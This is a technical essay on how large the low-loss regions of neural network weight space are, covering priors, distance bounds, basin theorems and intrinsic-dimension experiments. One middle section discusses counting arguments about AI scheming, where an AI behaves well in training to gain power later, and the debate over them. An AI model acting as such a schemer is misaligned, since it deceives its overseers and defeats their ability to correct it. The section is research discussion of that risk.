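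Watanabe concludes that positive priors are better for prediction, while the Jeffreys prior may be better for identifying how many units the true function needs. A positive prior helps even if no setting of the network matches the truth. The bound on the learner's error then depends on the number of hidden units, k, that best balances how closely k units can approximate the truth against how much they add to λ. This k is small when there are few examples and grows with more data.

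In the two-weight model, the Jeffreys density is zero everywhere. The slope ab has derivative b with respect to a and derivative a with respect to b. For input 1, the Fisher matrix therefore has, up to a constant, diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries ab, so its determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0. This happens because the two weights describe only a one-dimensional family of functions. ReLU networks have the same problem, because their layers can be rescaled without changing the function.

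We can still apply the idea to the slope itself. With Gaussian noise, the Fisher information of the slope is constant, so the coordinate-free measure is ordinary length on the line of slopes. That line is infinite, so we need to choose a range. Weights between −8 and 8 can produce slopes from −64 to 64. In the table, we compare drawing the slope uniformly from that range with drawing each weight uniformly between −8 and 8. We allow an error of 0.01 for each target.

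| Target slope | Uniform slope | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ (12.6 bits) | 1.5 × 10⁻³ (9.4 bits) |
| 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ (12.6 bits) | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ (10.6 bits) |
| 60 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ (12.6 bits) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ (16.6 bits) |

Under a uniform measure on slopes, the low-loss sets for the three targets are equally small. Under a uniform measure on weights, the set for slope 0 is more than twice as large as the set for slope 1 and about 150 times as large as the set for slope 60. Uniform weights give slope z a density of ln(64/|z|)/128, compared with 1/128 for a uniform slope, so the density is higher for slopes below about 24 in absolute value and lower for larger ones.

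### Counting arguments about what AI systems will want

The choice between functions, weights and programs is also central to a dispute about AI risk. Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming considers whether a future AI system might behave well in training only to gain power for its own purposes. One argument in the report is that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, while a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals. If so, there are "more" schemers, and training should produce one, other things being equal. Carlsmith prefers the looser argument that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something makes training avoid it.

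Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parallel argument that reaches a false conclusion. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. More functions overfit than generalize, so training should produce overfitting.

One example is the addition of two four-digit numbers, with 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. That makes about 10^430,100,828 functions. If every function has equal weight, the fraction that fits a training set of 992 problems is about 2^-14,200, or 14,200 bits. Among the functions that fit, the share that gets more than half of the remaining problems right was too small for software to compute, though a rough estimate is one in 10^185,000,000. Yet networks trained on this task generalize.

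Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to prefer one. They reject the principle in general because its result depends on how one divides the possibilities. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

Several critics replied that counting functions was the mistake. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, said the argument for scheming is about infinite binary strings, which represent programs. Counting these strings doesn't predict overfitting, because shorter programs leave more digits free, as in Bushnaq's comparison. If the correct rule needs 100 digits and memorizing the training data needs 600, then 2^500 times as many strings encode the rule as encode memorization, even if each way of filling in the digits that memorization leaves free gives different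 answers on new inputs.

A later comment on the essay argues that this count could still favor schemers. A program needs extra digits to specify a particular goal, such as helpfulness. It can be shorter if it contains only "the goal is" and then reads whatever digits come next, but its goal is then arbitrary. Each arbitrary goal is unlikely, but together they could be more likely than the intended one.

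Belrose finds the version about programs even less convincing than the one about functions. Predicting by averaging over all programs is physically impossible, and there is no reason to assume that conclusions about it carry over to gradient descent. "You have to define a measure", Belrose wrote in the comments, and whether networks of some kind have a large measure is then an empirical question. For neural networks, Belrose favors the Gaussian process that random weights induce. Functions whose outputs change slowly with their inputs are more likely under this process, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior abruptly when subtle cues suggest that it can get away with scheming.

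In the 2025 experiment by Mingard and colleagues, networks with σ = 8 were strongly biased toward simple functions, but complex functions were still more likely overall because there were so many of them. The share of schemers would likewise depend on both how many scheming functions there are and how probable each one is. The original counting argument uses only the number, and the argument from smoothness uses only the probability. Mingard and colleagues could combine the two because researchers can list Boolean functions and measure their complexity, which they can't do for an AI system's goals. An infinitely wide network at initialization also leaves out feature learning.

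A reviewer of the essay asked what counting the possibilities still adds once they have different weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost all possible values for its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is near 0.6. The answer was that each count is multiplied by a probability, and that under every reasonable measure most of the outcomes still differ from what people want. The reviewer pointed to an experiment in which a system learned to run to the right-hand end of a video game level instead of collecting the coin that was always there. Moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes was enough to fix this, even though an astronomical number of other strategies would also have fitted the training data.

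Defenders of the counting argument reply that the video game system couldn't scheme. Once a system understands its training well enough, giving the right answers serves almost any goal, so the training loss no longer separates good goals from bad ones. Systems with very different goals would then all lie in the low-loss set, and the measure and the search method would determine which one training finds. The defenders concede, however, that deception takes extra computation because the system has to track both the truth and its cover story, so a measure that penalizes slow programs would give schemers less weight.

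The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others. In a network, the weights explain the function, so this rule would forbid assigning equal probability to functions but might allow it for weights. Belrose and Pope don't accept the rule, and they argue that it wouldn't save the argument for scheming anyway. In their view, a goal is a summary of how a system behaves rather than a separate part that causes the behavior.

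*Counting arguments in AI safety* compares going from whole systems to their goals with projecting the Earth onto a flat map, which makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. In the comments, its author adds that of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the counted objects are from what training selects.

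## Distance and random slices as measures of size

The probability that a random draw lands in a set and the distance from a typical draw to that set are different measures of size. In two or three dimensions they tend to agree, since a set that random draws rarely hit is usually far from a typical draw. With millions of weights, a set can have almost no probability and still lie close to almost every starting point.

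### Rare sets that are close to everything

Suppose a program draws each of n weights from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and let A be a set of weight settings with probability 2^(−B). By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the sets of this probability that are hardest to get close to are half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary). For any distance r, a draw is at least as likely to land within r of A as within r of a half-space with the same probability.

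The distance to a half-space is easy to calculate. Let it contain every setting whose first weight exceeds aσ. A draw lands there with probability at most e^(−a²/2), and setting this probability to 2^(−B) gives a ≤ √(2B ln 2). Half of all draws have a positive first weight, and all of these are within aσ of the half-space. So at least half of all draws lie within

σ·√(2B ln 2)

of A. Allowing another 3σ covers 99.9 percent of them.

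A target that is a million bits small, meaning that random draws would hit it once in 2^1,000,000 attempts, is about 1,180σ from the starting weights. In a network with 100 million weights, a typical draw has length σ√n, or 10,000σ, so the starting weights need to change by only about 12 percent of their length to reach the target.

The bound reaches the full length of the weight vector when B = n/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per weight. Beyond that it is uninformative, because it allows the target to be farther away than the origin. For the region that Scherlis and Belrose measured around Pythia 31M, B is an estimated 39 bits per weight. If σ is each weight's own initial spread, the bound is about 41,000σ and a typical draw has length 5,600σ.

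In the two-weight model with σ = 0.1, the target band is both rare and far from most draws. Its probability is about 2^−148, for which the bound gives a distance of 1.43. The median draw is about 1.34 from the band, although a typical draw is only about 0.14 from the origin.

Other targets are much closer than the bound requires. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of p fixed features, each 1 or −1, and the weights have standard deviation 1/√p. Before training, the output on one example follows a bell curve centered at 0 with standard deviation 1. It is within 0.01 of a target of 1 with probability 0.0048, or about 2^−7.7, so the target is 7.7 bits small for any p. The shortest move that corrects an error e shifts each weight by e/p, for a total distance of e/√p, which shrinks as p grows.

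With 1,000 examples whose feature patterns are at right angles to one another, the target has a measure of about 2^-7,700. If the starting weight vector has length 1, its typical distance from the target is 0.045 when p is a million. Raising p to 100 million reduces that distance to 0.0045 but doesn't change the target's measure. Requiring an exact fit reduces the measure to zero but hardly changes the distance.

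Amari (2020), in *Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood*, argues geometrically that a wide network with random weights can fit the training examples after a small change to its weights. The network's outputs on those examples depend on only a few of the p directions in weight space. A random vector of length 1 has only a tiny component in any few given directions, so a small correction along them is enough. For a fixed number of examples, the correction shrinks as 1/√p. The simple version of the argument fails once the number of examples exceeds roughly √p.

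### How a basin can be large when its target is tiny

A nearby solution doesn't help gradient descent if the loss doesn't indicate its direction. If the loss were 0 on A and 1 everywhere else, the gradient would be zero at almost every starting point, however close A was. Several theorems from 2018 and 2019 show that very wide networks don't have this problem.

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and squared error. The output weights are fixed at random signs, and gradient descent trains the rest. Suppose that there are N training inputs of length 1, no two of them parallel, and that the labels are bounded. If the number of hidden units is at least of order

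N⁶ / (q⁴·η³),

then training converges to zero loss with probability at least 1 − η over the initial weights. Here q is the smallest eigenvalue of an N × N matrix that describes how much a training step on one example changes the output on another.

The proof tracks the network's outputs rather than its weights. As long as the matrix stays close to its initial value, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−qt), where t is training time. The matrix depends on which units are active on which examples. In a wide network, each unit's weights need to move only a little, so few units switch on or off and the matrix barely changes. Each unit's weights move a distance of order 1/√m, where m is the number of units, so the total distance stays bounded as m grows, while the length of the full weight vector grows as √m.

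Jacot and colleagues had already described this behavior in the limit of infinite width, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved related results for deeper networks. Such theorems can require impractically large widths. Because q is at most ½, the expression above exceeds 10²² for 1,000 examples and a 10 percent chance of failure. The theorem shows what is possible in principle but doesn't explain how networks of ordinary width train.

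Flint's basin and target can have very different sizes under the same measure. With η = 0.1, the basin has at least 90 percent of the initialization probability, so its negative log probability is at most about 0.15 bits. The exact solutions still have probability zero, and a tolerance band around them can have a negative log probability of thousands of bits. Gradient descent maps nearly all of the starting probability into this band because the band passes close to nearly every starting point and the loss decreases towards it.

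*On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) has a more general but weaker result. For ReLU networks of any depth, under mild conditions on the data and the loss, a random starting point is overwhelmingly likely to have a continuous path to a global minimum along which the loss always falls. The probability rises with width. The result shows only that such a path exists, so an optimizer may still fail to follow it.

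None of these results is specific to solutions that generalize. The theorem by Du and colleagues holds for any bounded labels, including random ones, so a large basin implies that training will fit the examples, but not that the network will do well on new inputs.

### Training inside a random slice

One can also judge a target by how easily a random slice through weight space runs into it. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, picked a random starting point θ₀ and d random directions, the columns of a matrix P, and then trained only the d coordinates z in

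θ = θ₀ + P·z.

They raised d until training succeeded, and called the first successful value the intrinsic dimension.

Their simplest example has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, and the weights in each group must sum to a given number. The solutions form a flat surface of dimension 990. With probability 1, a random slice hits this surface if it has ten dimensions but not if it has nine, so the intrinsic dimension is 10, the codimension of the surface.

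For real networks, Li and colleagues counted a slice as successful if it reached 90 percent of the performance of ordinary training.

| Task and network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST with shuffled pixels, LeNet | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST with random labels, fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
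| ImageNet, SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 |
| Balancing a pendulum, fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Playing Pong from pixels, convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

The network that needed 190,000 dimensions to memorize random labels needed only about 750 for the correct ones. Slicing can therefore distinguish a simple target function from a random one, whereas counting every function equally gives both the same size. Across 20 fully connected networks on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly every extra weight added a dimension to the solution set without adding a constraint.

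Li and colleagues say that they measured the dimension of the solution set, not its volume. A slice gives a short description of a solution, because two random seeds and 750 numbers specify the whole MNIST network. At 32 bits each, the 750 numbers take 24,000 bits, compared with 6.4 million for storing every weight. If all bit strings for those numbers are equally likely, the solutions in the slice have a total probability of at least 2^−24,000. This bound is little help in estimating the chance of drawing a solution from the full initialization distribution, because the slice has probability zero under that distribution.

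The 90 percent standard is also lenient. Li and colleagues found that fully matching a well-tuned network can take nearly as many dimensions as there are weights. By contrast, *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained to satisfy a physical equation reached the same loss in slices of only ten dimensions as in ordinary training, though more slowly.

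*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* defines a set's intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional slice meets the set with probability 1. For flat sets this is the codimension, but curved sets can behave differently. In three-dimensional space, a random line meets a plane with probability 1, but random lines and planes can both miss a ball, so the ball's surface has an intrinsic dimension of 3 even though it is two-dimensional like the plane. Every bounded set needs slices of the full dimension, unless the definition requires only a high probability instead of probability 1.

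The paper also bounds the intrinsic dimension when a large ReLU network with one hidden layer has to compute exactly the same function as a small one. If the large network has 10 inputs and 100 hidden units, and the small one has 3 hidden units, the intrinsic dimension is between 124 and 133, out of 1,200 weights. Half of 133 is 66.5, the same as Watanabe's bound on λ for networks of these sizes. Since λ is half the codimension for a smooth surface, the two approaches agree here. Each unnecessary hidden unit adds 1 to the intrinsic dimension, because it takes one constraint on the weights to remove the unit's effect.

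### Which slices meet the target

A slice through a starting point meets a target exactly when it contains a direction that leads from that point to the target, so only the target's outline as seen from that point matters. In the two-weight model, a random line through the origin meets the band whenever the line's slope is positive, which has probability ½. The probability is also ½ for the exact curve, which has no area, and for the band around slope 100. For random lines through (0.9, 0.9) the probability is 74 percent, and through (1, 1) it is 100 percent.

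Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, used this picture to explain why success appears so suddenly as d grows. They project the tolerance band onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting point and compute the projection's Gaussian width w. Let g be a random vector whose coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Then w is half the projection's extent along g, multiplied by the length of g and averaged over many such vectors. For the set of all unit vectors in a k-dimensional subspace, w² is about k, so w² acts as an effective dimension.

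A theorem by Yehoram Gordon, known as the escape theorem, then limits the chance of a hit. Let k = n − d be the number of dimensions the slice lacks. If k exceeds w²,

probability of a miss ≥ 1 − 3.5·exp( −(k/√(k+1) − w)² / 18 ).

Slices with d well below n − w² therefore almost always miss the low-loss set. Slices with d well above n − w² almost always hit it if its projection is convex on the sphere. For other shapes, the theory guarantees only that these slices hit the projection's convex hull, which is the projection with its dents filled in.

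For convex targets, an equivalent rule uses the statistical dimension of the cone C of all directions from the starting point to the target. This is the average squared length of a random Gaussian vector after projection onto C, and it equals k when C is a k-dimensional subspace. *Living on the edge* (2013) proves that a random d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space is likely to share a direction with C if d plus the statistical dimension of C is greater than n, and unlikely to if the sum is less than n. The critical slice dimension is therefore n minus the statistical dimension of C.

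Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, apply this rule to a ball of radius ρ whose center is a distance D away. The critical dimension is then about n·(1 − ρ²/D²). If D is ten times ρ, the slices need about 99 percent of all dimensions. If the loss instead depends on only k directions, the critical dimension can be close to k, however many weights there are.

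This measure can differ greatly from distance. Of all sets with the same probability, a half-space is the most remote, yet almost every line through a starting point meets it. In the example with 100 million weights and a half-space of probability 2^−1,000,000, a random direction has a component of only about 1/10,000 towards the boundary. The line therefore meets the half-space about 12 million σ away, over a thousand times the length of the weight vector. Cheng and colleagues exclude such distant intersections from their theorem by counting only the part of the target within a fixed radius of the starting point.

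### Predicting the critical dimension

Nobody can compute the statistical dimension for a real network's tolerance band, so Cheng and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic bowl. Let hᵢ be its curvature in direction i and Δᵢ the distance from the starting point to the minimum in that direction. For a slice of dimension d, they first find the number κ that satisfies

d = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + κ),

and then estimate the lowest excess loss in the slice as

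½ · Σ Δᵢ² · κhᵢ/(hᵢ + κ).

A larger slice gives a smaller κ and a smaller remaining loss. The predicted critical dimension is the smallest d that brings this loss to the tolerance ε. If k directions have equal curvature and the rest are flat, the formula reduces to d = k·(1 − ε/L₀), where L₀ is the initial excess loss.

An earlier formula for the critical dimension, by Larsen and colleagues, uses only the curvatures and the total distance to the minimum. The new formula also uses the direction of the minimum. In tests on artificial bowls, Cheng and colleagues varied the direction while keeping the curvatures and the distance fixed. The critical dimension changed by up to a factor of 37, and the new formula predicted it with a median error of 0.45 percent.

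They also tested quadratic models built from the measured curvature of small trained networks. In six cases, the formula's prediction was within 1 percent of the dimension at which half of the random slices reached the tolerance. But the formula predicts success in the quadratic model, which needn't match success in real training. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the quadratic model gave 431 dimensions, whereas real training needed between 3,072 and 6,144, depending on how they generated the slices. For a small fully connected network on MNIST, the quadratic model gave 1,478 dimensions, and real training needed fewer, between 939 and 1,195. The two tests define success differently, but gaps this large make the formula hard to use for choosing d.

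The table gives the dimension at which half of the real training runs reached a loss within 0.05 of ordinary training's. Where there are two numbers, they come from two ways of generating slices.

| Network and task | Weights | Slice dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected, MNIST | 6,634 | 939–1,195 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 19,466 | 3,072–6,144 |
| ViT-Tiny (a transformer for images), CIFAR-10 | 1,806,538 | About 380–600 |
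| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 1,823,908 | About 3,100–3,300 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11,173,962 | About 6,000 |

The larger networks had easier targets, which may be why they seem to need so few dimensions. The target for ViT-Tiny was the loss reached by ordinary training, which got only 35.6 percent of CIFAR-10 test images right. When Cheng and colleagues trained the full ResNet-18 more carefully, its loss fell so far that no slice in their original range could match it. In a later comparison, with better training for both methods, a slice of about a million dimensions (9.4 percent of the number of weights) reached 90.3 percent test accuracy, compared with 90.0 percent for the full network.

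The optimizer also affects how many dimensions are needed. The small convolutional network needed 1.6 to 2 times as many with SGD as with AdamW, a variant of Adam. A run can fail even when the slice meets the target, so these measurements are upper estimates of the geometric threshold.

### Moving the reference point

How large a low-loss set appears in these experiments depends on the point that the random slices pass through. Larsen and colleagues trained networks normally for 4, 8 or 16 steps before restricting them to a random slice. More initial steps reduced the number of dimensions the slice needed to reach high accuracies. Larsen and colleagues explain this by comparing the low-loss set to the moon, which fills more of the sky as one gets closer.

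They then chose the main directions of an earlier complete training run. Slices along these directions reached full accuracy with just 20 to 60 dimensions, whereas random slices needed far more. The low number isn't evidence that the target is large, because they built the slices to pass near a target the earlier run had already found.

Moving the reference point closer to the solution doesn't always lower the critical dimension. In the quadratic model of the small convolutional network, Cheng and colleagues moved the reference point from the initial weights to those of a short training run. This cut the distance to the solution from 9.5 to 4.9 but raised the critical dimension from 431 to 744. The remaining displacement can point in directions that are harder for a slice to cover, and the result also depends on the tolerance.

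Pretraining moves the reference point much further. Cheng and colleagues adapted bert-tiny, a small pretrained language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Half the runs succeeded with 1,792 to 2,560 dimensions, or about 0.5 percent of the 413,314 weights they allowed to change. The small networks trained from scratch needed 14 to 32 percent, though the tasks and success criteria differed. Gan and Isola cite a 2026 result by Morris and colleagues in which updating 13 parameters was enough to learn mathematical reasoning tasks.

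Gan and Isola also explain why perturbing pretrained weights can improve a model at a single task. Pretraining minimizes the average loss over many kinds of text, so its result need not be the best nearby point for any one task, which leaves room for improvement in many directions. In their tests, random guessing around untrained weights achieved almost nothing at any model size. Around pretrained weights, guessing failed for a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights and began to work well at about 1.5 billion.

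The size of the target also depends on what counts as an improvement. On a set of school mathematics problems, an ensemble of perturbed 3-billion-weight models answered 86.7 percent correctly. The ensemble repaired the answer format on 19.0 percent of all problems, and on another 12.3 percent it correctly answered problems the original model had got wrong. A target defined by the benchmark score is therefore larger than one defined by better reasoning.

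The isoperimetric bound also applies to Gaussian perturbations of the pretrained weights. With a standard deviation of 0.005 and 7 billion weights, a typical perturbation has length 418. If one perturbation in a thousand improves the model, at least half of all perturbed models lie within a distance of 0.019 of an improved one. The same bound would hold for any set of perturbations with the same probability, whether or not they improve the model.

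The width of the bell curve is also a choice. Gan and Isola compared models of different sizes using the same standard deviation per weight. The length of a perturbation then grows as the square root of the number of weights, so their samples lay eight times as far from the center for the 32-billion-weight model as for the half-billion-weight one. They therefore measured the rise in density with model size across neighborhoods of different radii, and a comparison at equal distance could give a different trend.
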